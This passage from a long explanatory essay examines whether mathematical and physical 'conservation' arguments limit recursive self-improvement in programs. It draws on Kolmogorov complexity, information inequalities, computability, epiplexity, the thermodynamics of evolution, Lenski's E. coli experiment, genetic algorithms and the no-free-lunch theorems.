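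Time is a more serious problem than incompleteness. The number of candidate programs doubles with each extra bit of length, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try every 100-bit program. Yampolskiy describes this kind of search as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice, and Zhang and colleagues report that working systems have replaced the proofs with tests on sample problems. The Gödel machine is therefore good evidence that logic does not forbid self-improvement, but it provides almost no evidence about how much a real program could improve itself.

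Wang's *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement*, on a university course page, gives a similar result on a much smaller scale. It defines a restricted class of self-improving systems and shows that one of them is computable. Yampolskiy also cites the "no free lunch" theorems against blind searches for better programs, but these theorems average over every possible problem, and real problems are not a random sample of those.

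### A billion rewrites and 30 bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

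Suppose that a deterministic program P₁, with no input from outside, writes a successor P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. Anyone who has P₁ can recover version n by following a short instruction: run the program, then run the program it writes, and stop at number n. This instruction, together with P₁ and the number n, is a complete description of Pₙ. Hence

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is a constant. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. After a billion rewrites the program's complexity can have grown by about 30 bits, plus roughly ten for the marking and the constant.

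Matt Mahoney, a programmer, drafted a version of this bound in 2008. A few months earlier, in the mailing-list message *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he had asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out genetic algorithms and any outside information on how to improve. Yampolskiy summarises the definitions Mahoney then proposed. A goal is a rule that gives every output a score. A program has the goal if its score never falls and keeps rising as it gets more time. One program improves on another if it has the same goal and, roughly, gets higher scores in the same time. An RSI program writes a successor that improves on it, the successor does the same, and so on without end. Mahoney showed that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy concludes from this that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

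But Mahoney's bound applies to infinite sequences in which every program is better than the one before, so it can't show that improvement is impossible. If anything, it shows that endless improvement, by this definition, requires hardly any growth in complexity. Suppose the goal is to print as large a number as possible. A program could contain a constant that sets the size of its output, and each rewrite could add one to the constant. After a billion rewrites, each version has printed a larger number than the last, and the constant takes up 30 bits, which is the growth that the bound allows.

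Mahoney called his own example of such a program "rather trivial". The correspondent Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that self-rewriting is an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program's code and its data. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, an RSI program was no different from any program whose output improves with more time. He still wanted to reserve the term for systems that use only the information they started with, which excludes machine learning, human education and evolution.

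A program can have low complexity and still be very capable. A short program could search through all programs up to a certain length, with a time limit on each, for the one that sorts a set of test lists fastest. Given enough time, it might start from the slow method of comparing every pair and find merge sort. The program it finds is no more complex than the instructions for the search, because those instructions already determine the result.

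High complexity, on the other hand, doesn't require any ability. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* gives several examples. The whole universe might have a complexity of only 500 bits, if that is enough to write down the laws of physics. The Earth alone would have a much higher complexity, because its description must also specify where in the universe it is. In a computer simulation, 10⁴⁴ organisms could compete for a trillion years, and the winner would still be no more complex than the rules of the tournament. Changing the winner at random in a few million places would increase its complexity enormously.

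Yudkowsky also identifies the mistake in a more careful version of the argument, which starts from the theorem that any program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to N bits long must itself have a complexity of about N or more. People then infer that a program which becomes more complex will be able to solve more problems, and that a program which cannot become more complex cannot improve. This treats a necessary condition as if it were sufficient. Most programs are far below the theoretical maximum for their complexity, so they can improve a great deal without becoming more complex.

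The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* considers another version of the argument, in which a machine can only build machines it could already simulate, so building them would add nothing. One reply in the discussion is that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

Yampolskiy attempts a formal proof along similar lines. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of its method, so it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. This proof relies on two meanings of "can". If a program "can" solve whatever it would eventually solve after any amount of rewriting, then by definition its successors add nothing to what it can do. If "can" means solving the problem within a time limit, there is no contradiction. A program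 that uses the slow sorting method cannot sort a million items in a second. If it works for a month to find a better method, it can then sort them in a second, and sort every later list just as quickly.

### Information about the rest of the world

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information an object contains, without regard to what the information is about. The data processing inequality concerns information about something in particular. Let W be a fact about the world, X some data that bear on it, and Y anything that a program computes from X. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing disappear when one learns another. The inequality is

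I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Y comes from X alone, so it adds no information about W to what X already carries. X and Y together therefore carry exactly I(X; W). Y alone can't carry more than the two together, so I(Y; W) is at most I(X; W).

For example, if a safe has a four-digit code, there are about 13.3 bits of uncertainty about it. A note with the first two digits gives about 6.6 bits. A program can't use the note to narrow the remaining 100 possibilities, however much it computes and however intelligent it is or becomes.

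In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved a counterpart of this inequality for individual objects, which doesn't require any probabilities. The algorithmic mutual information of two objects x and y is the amount by which their separate complexities exceed the complexity of the pair:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

According to Levin's law, when a program f runs on x, its output can share more information with y than x does, but only by at most the complexity of f, apart from small terms. Letting the program toss coins hardly helps, because the chance of gaining m bits this way is at most about 1 in 2ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

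Both laws restrict where information about the world can come from. If the program can try codes on the safe, it will get in after at most 100 attempts, but each failed attempt gives it some information about the code. The lock's response is an external signal, and the laws apply only to what happens between such signals.

These laws come closer than anything else in mathematics to supporting Thomas's claim that an AI can discover a security flaw but cannot invent. They set an upper limit but don't conserve anything, since a program can always destroy information. They also don't support his distinction between discovering and inventing. The rules of arithmetic determine which sorting methods are fast just as completely as a program's code determines where its flaws are. If the flaw counts as "already there", so does every algorithm anyone will ever invent.

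### The Turing jump

A more recent result concerns which problems a program can solve at all. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of the self-improvement literature, credit it to a 2026 paper by Chien-Ping Lu. Computability theory arranges problems in layers. The lowest contains everything an ordinary program can solve, given unlimited time and memory. The next contains what a program could solve by also consulting an "oracle", an imaginary device that always correctly answers whether a program will eventually halt. The step from one layer to the next is called the "Turing jump". Under Lu's modelling assumptions, a system that revises itself finitely many times, using only its own resources, stays in the layer where it began. To leave that layer, it would need something like reliable access to an outside oracle.

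A single ordinary program can carry out all the revisions and then run the final version, so an ordinary program could already compute anything the final version can.

The result rules out a program that improves itself until it can solve the halting problem. But the slow sorting program and the fast one are in the same layer, and so are a chess program that loses to beginners and one that beats the world champion. Chen and colleagues conclude that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims, and that internal revision supports only the first. Yampolskiy cites a related argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who places an upper limit on human-level intelligence in this kind of hierarchy and doubts that machines will rise above it. Even so, Wiedermann expects future machines to be much faster and more reliable than humans at solving the problems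 humans can solve.

### The factors of 3,599

All these theorems leave out how long a computation takes. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, even if that program would take a trillion years to run. The data processing inequality treats every consequence of the data as known as soon as the data are known. The layers of computability allow unlimited time. In effect, the theorems measure information for an observer who can do any calculation instantly.

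For such an observer, the number 3,599 already contains its factors. Nobody needs any further facts to work out that they are 59 and 61, so in this sense the answer adds no information. A person still has to find them. Dividing by each prime number in turn succeeds only on the seventeenth try. But 3,599 is one less than 3,600, which is 60², so

3,599 = 60² − 1² = (60 − 1) × (60 + 1) = 59 × 61

A program that started with trial division and worked out the difference-of-squares method itself would become much faster at factoring numbers whose factors are close together. It would be a better program even though the rules of arithmetic already determined everything it had learned.

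The difference matters in practice for larger numbers. RSA encryption involves publishing the product of two large primes and relies on nobody being able to factor it in time. If information meant only what is measured in these theorems, publishing the product would be the same as publishing the factors.

The gap in the conservation argument is therefore in its first premise, which relies on the wrong quantity, as Descartes' followers did. If "capability" means information in this sense, a sealed program can create at most a little of it, but it can improve without creating any. The theorems do not show that capability is conserved if the word means what a program can do in an hour on a particular computer.

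### Information for a limited observer

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the information that the older theories leave out. It starts from a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training program are short, so by the usual measures the trained AlphaZero contains almost no information. Yet it takes up megabytes and plays better than any human.

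Their measure depends on how much computing the observer can do. One way to transmit a set of data is to send a program that predicts the data, followed by corrections for whatever the program gets wrong. Consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes the expected total length as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average. The second term is the expected length of the corrections. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computing time can find in them. The expected length of its corrections is the "time-bounded entropy", which measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly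 repeated pattern has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic program can increase time-bounded entropy. Their example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. (Such generators exist if the standard assumptions of cryptography are true.) If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the string's ordinary entropy is still 256 bits, although it looks like nearly a million to an observer with limited time. The computation has created information for that observer, but the information is useless, and the string's epiplexity stays close to zero.

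The evidence that computation can create *structure* comes mostly from experiments. In one of them, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. That makes eight possible patterns, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

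- **Rule 15** produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it almost at once, and there was little more to learn.
- **Rule 30** produces what looks like noise. The models made no progress.
- **Rule 54** produces complex patterns that are partly predictable. The models kept improving as they got more computing time, and they absorbed a large amount of structure.

The rules are equally short, and the experimenters used the same amount of computing on each, so neither the length of a program nor the work it does determines how much can be learned from its output. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, some listing the moves and then the final position, and others giving the final position first. Under the older theories, the order doesn't change the total information. Models that saw the position first had a harder task and learned more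 structure, though the difference disappeared when they had little computing time.

However, a follow-up paper, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), points out that the epiplexity of data can collapse if the learner receives the code that generated it. A model that knew rule 54 could apply it 48 times and would have nothing left to discover. This matters for self-improvement because a program that generates its own practice material has the code.

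But code can substitute for its output only if there is time to run it. Applying rule 54 takes almost no time, whereas AlphaZero's training took thousands of hours on specialised chips. Someone who had the training program but not those hours would gain a great deal from being given the trained system. Likewise, a self-improving program's present code may completely determine its future discoveries, but the program doesn't have them until it has done the computation.

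Epiplexity is a new and still imprecise measure. Finzi and colleagues estimate it in two ways, and the estimates often differ several-fold, though they tend to rank datasets in the same order. The theorem that proves high epiplexity exists guarantees only that it can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which is far less than they see in practice. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task. It does not predict how much a program can improve. It is useful here because it gives an exact sense in which computation can create information, which removes the apparent paradox.

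### What the theorems do cap

Some kinds of improvement do have mathematical limits. A sealed program cannot learn facts about the world that its code and data do not already determine, such as the other two digits of the safe's code. This limit is strict and matters a great deal for any program that deals with particular people, places or events.

A program's complexity limits what it can predict. For any program that predicts sequences of zeros and ones, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. Describing this sequence takes only a description of the predictor and a few extra bits. So no program can learn to predict every sequence that is slightly more complex than itself, and by Mahoney's bound a sealed program cannot raise this limit much by rewriting itself. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*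 accepts this as the sound part of the complexity argument. But the sequence is constructed to defeat one predictor, and a program that fails on it could still keep getting better at predicting other things, such as the weather.

The halting problem limits what a program can work out in pure mathematics. The Busy Beaver function gives the largest number of steps that a program of a given size can run before it stops. Anyone who knew the value for programs of 100 states (a measure of a simple computer's size) could solve the halting problem for all of them by running each one for that many steps and checking whether it had stopped. Yudkowsky agrees that a self-improving mind with no outside input should never be able to work out this value. He adds that outside input would hardly help, because even if a light in the sky happened to flash the right answers, nobody would have grounds to trust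 it. He also thinks that a program without outside input could, in principle, become as good at mathematics as a whole civilisation before it reached the limit.

Many ordinary tasks have limits of their own. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which computer scientists have solved, so no program can play it better than the best existing ones. Most computer scientists also believe that no fast method can solve the hardest cases of certain problems exactly. Yampolskiy argues that if they are right, better answers to these problems will come only from more hardware and not from higher intelligence, but that doesn't follow, because a cleverer method can still give better approximate answers on the same hardware.

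Sorting shows how much a program can improve before it reaches a mathematical limit. Identifying the original order of a million different items takes about 18.5 million bits of information, and each comparison supplies at most one bit. Any method that works by comparing pairs therefore needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons on average if the items start in random order. A program that switched from the slow method to the merging method would cut its work by a factor of 25,000. Choosing its comparisons better could then save at most another 8% or so.

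## What does biological evolution show?

Evolution produced human beings from single-celled ancestors without needing an intelligent designer, so no law of nature can forbid capability from growing without one. This existence argument is the usual reply to the comparison with perpetual motion. Human beings are an example of such growth, while no inventor has ever exhibited a perpetual motion machine.

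A single real case refutes a claim that something is impossible. In Hall's parallel, every living cell is a self-reproducing machine, so the fact that engineers had not built a self-reproducing factory as of 2007 did not show that such machines are impossible.

### Does evolution break the second law?

Evolution is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, although some of its opponents say that it violates the law because living things have low entropy. The law forbids a fall in entropy only in isolated systems, and the Earth is an open one. It absorbs sunlight from a Sun at about 5,800 kelvin and radiates nearly the same amount of energy into space at about 300 kelvin. By the rule used earlier for heat engines (heat divided by temperature), every 1,000 joules absorbed bring in about 0.2 joules per kelvin of entropy, and every 1,000 joules radiated carry away about 3.3. Entropy on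 Earth can therefore fall, as long as it falls by no more than the difference.

In 2008 Daniel Styer, a physicist at Oberlin College, estimated how much of this allowance evolution uses. He supposed that each organism is 1,000 times "more improbable" than its counterpart of a century ago, meaning that 1,000 times fewer microscopic arrangements of matter fit its description. Entropy is k_B times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so each organism's entropy falls by k_B ln 1,000 per century, or about 10⁻²² joules per kelvin. *Entropy and evolution* (2008), a blog post about his article, gives the total for all living things as 302 joules per kelvin each second. Styer later published an erratum, and his *Remarks on Granville Sewell's treatment of "Entropy and Evolution"* (2015) gives the figure as less than 3.02. The Earth's entropy throughput is 4.2 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin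 each second, about 140 trillion times as much.

The weak point is the factor of 1,000, which Styer did not justify. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, argues that it is probably much too low. A cell of the bacterium E. coli contains about 4 million protein molecules, each a chain of about 300 amino acids. Suppose that fixing one amino acid in place reduces the number of possible arrangements only tenfold, which is a serious underestimate. Building one protein then reduces the number by a factor of 10²⁹⁹, and building all 4 million reduces it by roughly 10 to the power of a billion. Spread over the 40 million centuries of life's history, this is a factor of about 10²⁵ per century.

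The correction sounds devastating, but entropy depends on the logarithm of the factor. Replacing 1,000 with 10²⁵ makes the entropy reduction only about eight times larger. Since even 10²⁵ leaves out most of the chemistry of life, Bunn also worked out an upper limit that needs no such factor:

1. Imagine a dead Earth on which every atom now in living things floats in the atmosphere as part of a simple gas. This makes its entropy as high as possible.
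2. Treat all the living matter on the real Earth as having no entropy at all, as if every atom had to be in one exact state.
3. Living things contain material from fewer than 10⁴³ gas molecules, and each molecule accounts for about 10 k_B of entropy. The difference between the two Earths is therefore less than about 10⁴⁴ k_B.
4. Sunlight falling on the Earth produces about 3 × 10³⁷ k_B of entropy every second.

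Dividing the third figure by the fourth gives a few million seconds, so less than a year of sunlight would compensate for the entropy decrease required for all the life on Earth. Evolution has had four billion years. Klauber (2010), in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy*, compares evolution with something less controversial, the temperature difference between day and night. He roughly estimates that this difference lowers the Earth's entropy by more than 10¹² joules per kelvin each second, before other processes offset most of it.

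Granville Sewell, a mathematician who rejects evolution, argues that this kind of accounting is irrelevant because a rise in entropy somewhere else does not make an extremely improbable event more likely. His example is that scrap metal will not assemble itself into a computer just because two computers are rusting in the next room. He accepts that the second law as it stands does not prohibit evolution, but suggests that a future generalisation might. Under that generalisation, unintelligent forces would not do things that are describable on a large scale and extremely improbable on a microscopic one. Styer replies with the counterexamples of snow crystallising, hurricanes growing out of breezes and acorns becoming oak trees.

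Sewell's suggestion has the same form as the unknown-law argument against RSI. In *The "obvious implausibility" of evolution*, Styer (2020) points out that Darwin also found evolution hard to believe and that the physicist Ernst Mach resisted the idea of atoms until about 1911, so implausibility was a poor guide in both cases. There is also direct evidence that evolution happened, and no law can forbid something that has happened. Nobody has comparable evidence for unlimited self-improvement in software.

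### Where the improvement comes from

Sewell is right that a flow of energy does not explain evolution. Sunlight also falls on the Moon, and the second law holds there, but nothing has evolved. Styer says that the law "permits but does not require evolution".

The missing part of the explanation is selection, which moves information from the environment into genomes. If hares live on snow, and half have genes for white coats and half for brown, foxes will catch more of the brown ones, and after many generations nearly all the hares will be white. A biologist who had never seen the place could then guess the colour of the ground from the hares' DNA, which would have been impossible at the start. In *information geometry 8*, the mathematician John Baez compares this to science, in that the species makes guesses and gains information as the world weeds out the bad ones. He adds that an experimenter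 can get information only from guesses that could be wrong.

The data processing inequality limits only what happens between outside signals. It is no obstacle to evolution, because survival provides an outside signal in every generation.

Natural selection supplies little information per generation. Suppose that only the better half of a population breeds, that each survivor leaves two offspring, and that the offspring are copies of their parent. Then no type of genome can more than double its share of the population in one generation. If there are about a million equally common types (2²⁰), the best one needs at least 20 generations to take over. Picking one type out of 2²⁰ takes 20 bits, so the population gains at most one bit per generation. If only the best quarter breeds, the limit is two bits, and in general, keeping a fraction f supplies at most log₂(1/f) bits per generation.

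Some of this has to go toward maintaining the genome. In mammals, copying DNA introduces roughly one error per hundred million bases, and most errors that have an effect are harmful. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* stresses that selection mostly maintains information already in the genome. The post also applied the limit of one bit per generation to mammals, even with sexual reproduction, but a later addendum acknowledges that simulations did not match this limit.

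### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 how sex can exceed the one-bit limit. Suppose an animal has 10,000 genes, each in a good or a bad version, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The average animal has 7,500. If the genes vary independently, fitness has a standard deviation of about 43, and the fitter half of the population averages about 35 above the mean. Those animals breed, and each offspring gets a random mixture of its parents' genes. The mixing preserves the new average and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by almost as much.

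Sex can combine two good genes from different animals in one new genome. Without it, the genes compete, because the descendants of one animal displace those of the other. The gain from sex depends on the spread of scores, which grows with the square root of the number of genes. With 40,000 genes instead of 10,000, the gain would be about 70 per generation instead of 35. MacKay found that mutation alone brings the whole population up to about one bit per generation, while recombination can bring on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome.

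The result assumes that a gene's effect on fitness doesn't depend on the other genes. Real genes interact, and a version that helps in one combination may harm in another. An earlier calculation had put the limit at a small fraction of a bit per generation even with sexual reproduction, and its defender thinks MacKay's assumption is too unrealistic to apply to any real organism. *The "New Synthesis"*, a 2022 article on the genetics of adaptation, takes a middle position. It argues that arbitrary interactions make selection less efficient but some systematic ones make it more efficient, and that adaptation is most efficient when selection acts on very many genes with tiny effects.

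Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure genetic information by how far selection narrows the possible outcomes. If selection fixes n positions in a DNA sequence, each of which could have held any of four bases, it has contributed 2n bits. With asexual reproduction, the information gained per generation is at most

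N × C

where N is the size of the population and C measures, in bits, how unequally its members reproduce. If only the better half breeds, C is 1, so a population of 1,000 could gain up to 1,000 bits. The limit doubles if selection acts on both parents. These figures leave room for MacKay's result, though they cover information about the whole mix of genomes in the population, and a single genome can hold only part of it. If every member has the same expected number of offspring, C is zero. Selection then adds nothing, however many mutations occur.

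These estimates give very different limits for human evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, or 250,000 generations at 20 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 250,000 bits since then, or about 30 kilobytes. If MacKay's conditions held even roughly, the limit could be thousands of times higher.

### Thirty years of E. coli

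Richard Lenski's long-term experiment shows what happens when selection continues for tens of thousands of generations under constant conditions. In 1988 he started 12 populations of E. coli from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, according to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. The bacteria grow a hundredfold before the next transfer, which takes between six and seven doublings. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so the researchers can put equal numbers of evolved bacteria and their ancestors in one flask and see which multiply faster. The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze them all, according to *The stagnation paradox* (2021).

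During the first 2,000 generations or so, fitness rose in large steps. The gains then became much smaller, which might suggest that the bacteria were approaching a maximum. Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a curve with no maximum fits the data better. It is a power law, of the form

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. When Lenski's group fitted the curve to only the early part of the data, it predicted the later part accurately. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment*, found that it still worked when they extended the measurements from 50,000 generations to 60,000.

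Even with no maximum, fitness can grow very slowly. If a were 0.1, for example, doubling w would mean multiplying 1 + bt by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If the first doubling of fitness took a year, the second would take about 1,000 years and the third about a million.

Lenski gives two reasons for the slowdown. A beneficial mutation helps less in a strain that is already fit. These bacteria also reproduce without sex, so lineages with different beneficial mutations compete instead of combining them, which is the handicap in MacKay's model.

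"Fitter" here also means only better at outcompeting the ancestor in one particular medium, which is what the experiment selects for. *The stagnation paradox* notes that a newer strain need not grow faster than its ancestor when the two are grown separately. The evolved populations actually yield fewer cells than the ancestor under those conditions.

### How far the existence argument goes

Evolution is a counterexample to any general claim that systems can't improve, including the claim that only something more intelligent can produce intelligence. It doesn't refute the conservation argument, which concerns systems that receive nothing relevant from outside. Evolving populations receive sunlight, and their environment continually kills some of their members. Someone could therefore accept this history and still hold that a program can't improve if it receives nothing relevant from outside.

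Evolution is also not clearly a case of *self*-improvement. Mutation made some hares white, and the test was whether they survived better among snow and foxes. The hares contributed only the copying. If the "self" is all life on Earth, part of the test comes from inside, because much of any animal's environment consists of other organisms. That part becomes harder as life improves, since faster foxes select for faster hares, which select for faster foxes. The climate, the chemistry of the oceans and the Sun are still outside.

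Evolution took about four billion years to produce humans, so its timescale doesn't support expecting an intelligence explosion. It also doesn't limit how fast software could improve. A generation of hares takes about a year, while a generation of programs can take seconds, and an engineer who understands why a design failed doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

It is also unclear how much evolution can show about minds. Selection increases intelligence only where it helps organisms leave more descendants. Lenski's bacteria improved for 73,500 generations without becoming more intelligent. The improvement took place in genomes, over many lifetimes, whereas RSI would require a mind (or something like one) to improve its own ability to think. Hall concedes that the evidence from animals is discouraging on this point. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear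 limit. Humans learn rapidly in childhood and then settle into a stable understanding of the world, and no individual shows runaway self-improvement.

We also could not have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence. Suppose that life begins on a trillion planets and produces intelligence on only one. Everyone who asks how likely this was will live on the planet where it happened. Our existence therefore proves that evolution can produce intelligence but is very little evidence of how often it does. Crows and dolphins are better evidence, because they became clever separately from our ancestors and we would still be here if they had not. But they share our early history, so we can't use them to determine whether the first cells or the first nervous systems were a fluke.

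### Did evolution get better at evolving?

The reply most relevant to RSI is that evolution changed its own method. A population's capacity to produce useful variation, which biologists call evolvability, has itself evolved. Sex is the clearest example. Life began without it, and once it appeared, every later adaptation in a sexual species could draw on recombination. MacKay's comparison is in effect a theoretical swap test. With the same genome and the same proportion of survivors, sexual reproduction gains far more per generation than asexual reproduction, at least under his assumptions.

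Gene regulation, the system that switches genes on and off, is another example. An animal with longer legs needs longer bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels. If each required its own mutation, the change would almost never happen. Because the tissues of a growing limb adjust to one another, a small change in when or where a gene is active can produce a longer leg that works. In a 1969 passage that Hall quotes, the AI pioneer John McCarthy was puzzled by how small genetic changes could represent so many "interesting changes in the organism". The source of variation changed even in Lenski's flasks, where some populations evolved much higher mutation rates.

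Vasylenko and Livnat (2026) go further, proposing a theory of "interaction-based evolution" in which mutations reflect information built up in the genome over generations rather than occurring at random. If they are right, this information influences which mutations arise for selection to act on. Their theory departs from the standard view, and the argument that evolvability can improve does not depend on it.

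These examples meet the definition of RSI better than the hares' coats do, because an improvement raised the capacity for further improvement. But selection has no foresight, so sex could spread only because it helped, or did no fatal harm, at the time, not because it would be useful a million years later. Some gains in evolvability may therefore be side effects. Such gains were also rare, and between them evolution may have looked much like Lenski's curve, with each improvement harder to get than the last.

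Hall thinks evolution's long record of success needs a special explanation. He compares evolution with AM, a program from the 1970s that searched for mathematical concepts and soon stalled. Both search for something that works and build on what they find. But a larger structure can vary in more ways, so the search should get harder as the structures grow. Adding 100 bases to a genome multiplies the number of possible genomes by 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. By this reasoning, evolution "should have run out of steam" with single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall infers that some technique keeps shrinking the search as complexity grows, and that programmers could probably adapt it for software.

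Sex and gene regulation are plausible parts of such a technique, but the inference is uncertain. For well over a billion years all life was single-celled, which looks like a stall. A rare accident may have ended it, and we would be here to observe the result whether it was an accident or not. Evolution also had resources that no program has had. Styer's estimate implies about 10³² organisms alive at any time, so some of the progress that Hall credits to a technique may be due to the number of organisms. Hall concludes only that evolution "may constitute another" example of learning without limit, alongside the scientific community. If he is right about the technique, a program that copies evolution faithfully enough should be able to keep improving past the point where AM stopped.

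## What do genetic algorithms and evolving programs show?

Programmers have been copying evolution since the 1950s, so we have plenty of evidence about how it works outside biology. Evolutionary algorithms reliably improve whatever they work on, within limits. Improving an algorithm's ability to improve things is harder, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

All evolutionary algorithms, including genetic algorithms, repeat the same few steps:

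1. **Population.** Start with some candidates, usually random ones. A candidate might be a string of bits, a list of settings or a whole program.
2. **Variation.** Make new candidates by changing old ones at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two (crossover).
3. **Scoring.** Give each candidate a score with the fitness function.
4. **Selection.** Keep the better candidates, discard the rest, and go back to the second step.

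### From random bits to a hundred ones

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) analyses the simplest version, which has a population of one. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 ones. The algorithm starts with 100 random bits, about half of them ones. It then copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/100, and keeps the copy if it has at least as many ones as the original.

Suppose s zeros remain. The copy is sure to be better if it flips one of those zeros and leaves the other 99 bits alone. For any particular zero, the probability of this is

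(1/100) × (99/100)⁹⁹ ≈ 1/(100e)

where e is about 2.718. The chance of an improvement is therefore at least about s/(100e), and the average wait is at most about 100e/s copies. For a string of n bits, adding up the waits for every value of s gives a total that grows like

e · n · ln n

which is about 1,250 evaluations for 100 bits. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070. Blind guessing would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 10³⁰.

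Progress slows as fewer zeros remain. An improvement takes at most about five copies when 50 zeros are left, but the last zero takes about 270, a quarter of the whole run.

The mutation rate also matters. If each copy flipped ten bits on average instead of one, flipping the last zero would take about 340,000 copies, because nearly every copy would also turn some ones into zeros. An algorithm that learned to lower its own rate from ten flips to one would become much better at improving the string. But it could make this gain only once, because one flip per copy is about the best fixed rate for this problem.

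The mutations are random, so the fitness function must supply the information about where the target is. If it counted matches with a different hidden 100-bit pattern, the same algorithm would find that pattern just as quickly. The fitness function therefore supplies 100 bits of information, at most one bit per comparison.

A different fitness function can make the algorithm useless. If a string of 100 ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0, the algorithm gets no feedback on partial progress and does no better than guessing. A misleading score is even worse. Suppose the score counts *zeros*, except that 100 ones get the highest score. Selection then drives the string to 100 zeros, and it can reach 100 ones only if a copy flips every bit at once. That takes about 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, attempts.

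### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that such failures exactly balance the successes. According to their "no free lunch" theorem, all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function. In symbols,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every fitness function f, m is the number of candidates tested, d is the list of scores found, and a₁ and a₂ are any two algorithms.

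For example, suppose there are four candidates and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible fitness functions. An algorithm tests two candidates and finds a 0 and a 1. Four of the 16 functions fit these results. Each untested candidate scores 1 under two of those four functions and 0 under the other two. If all the functions are equally likely, the first two scores don't help the algorithm choose which candidate to test next.

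In Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), the programmer Jonathan Bartlett compares this theorem to the ban on perpetual motion. He considers the theorem "much more solid" because it relies purely on mathematics. He was responding to a program that began with 100 random combinations of mathematical operations and evolved them into learning algorithms, rediscovering several classic techniques within days. Bartlett was not surprised that the program could solve some problems, but he thought that expecting the same on larger and broader ones was a deep misunderstanding. His publisher, the Walter Bradley Center, is part of the Discovery Institute, the best-known organisation promoting intelligent design. Some of that movement's writers use the same theorems against biological evolution, but Bartlett's argument still has to be judged on its merits.

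Bartlett is right that no search is good for every problem. But the theorem averages over all possible fitness functions, and almost all of these are patternless, so one candidate's score gives no hint about any other's. Real problems have structure. For example, a slightly thicker beam usually makes a bridge slightly stronger. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved that the theorem holds for a narrower collection of problems only if every reshuffling of scores among the candidates gives another problem in the collection. The problems people want to solve don't form such a collection, because reshuffling the scores of a million bridge designs would almost always destroy this structure. An algorithm can therefore beat guessing on the problems that matter, which is all a self-improving program needs to do.

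William Dembski, a leading proponent of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks developed the objection into a principle they call "conservation of information". If a blind search succeeds with probability p and an assisted one with probability q, the assistance contributes "active information" of

log₂(q/p)

bits. With 1,250 guesses, a blind search for the hundred ones succeeds with a probability of about 1,250/2¹⁰⁰. The evolutionary algorithm succeeds within that budget about three times in four, so its active information is about 89 bits.

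Dembski and Marks argue that searching for a better search does not remove the need for these bits. The probability of success averaged over all possible searches is p, so at most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more. Finding one of these at random and then succeeding with it is at least as hard as the original problem. This is the conservation argument again, with active information as the conserved quantity.

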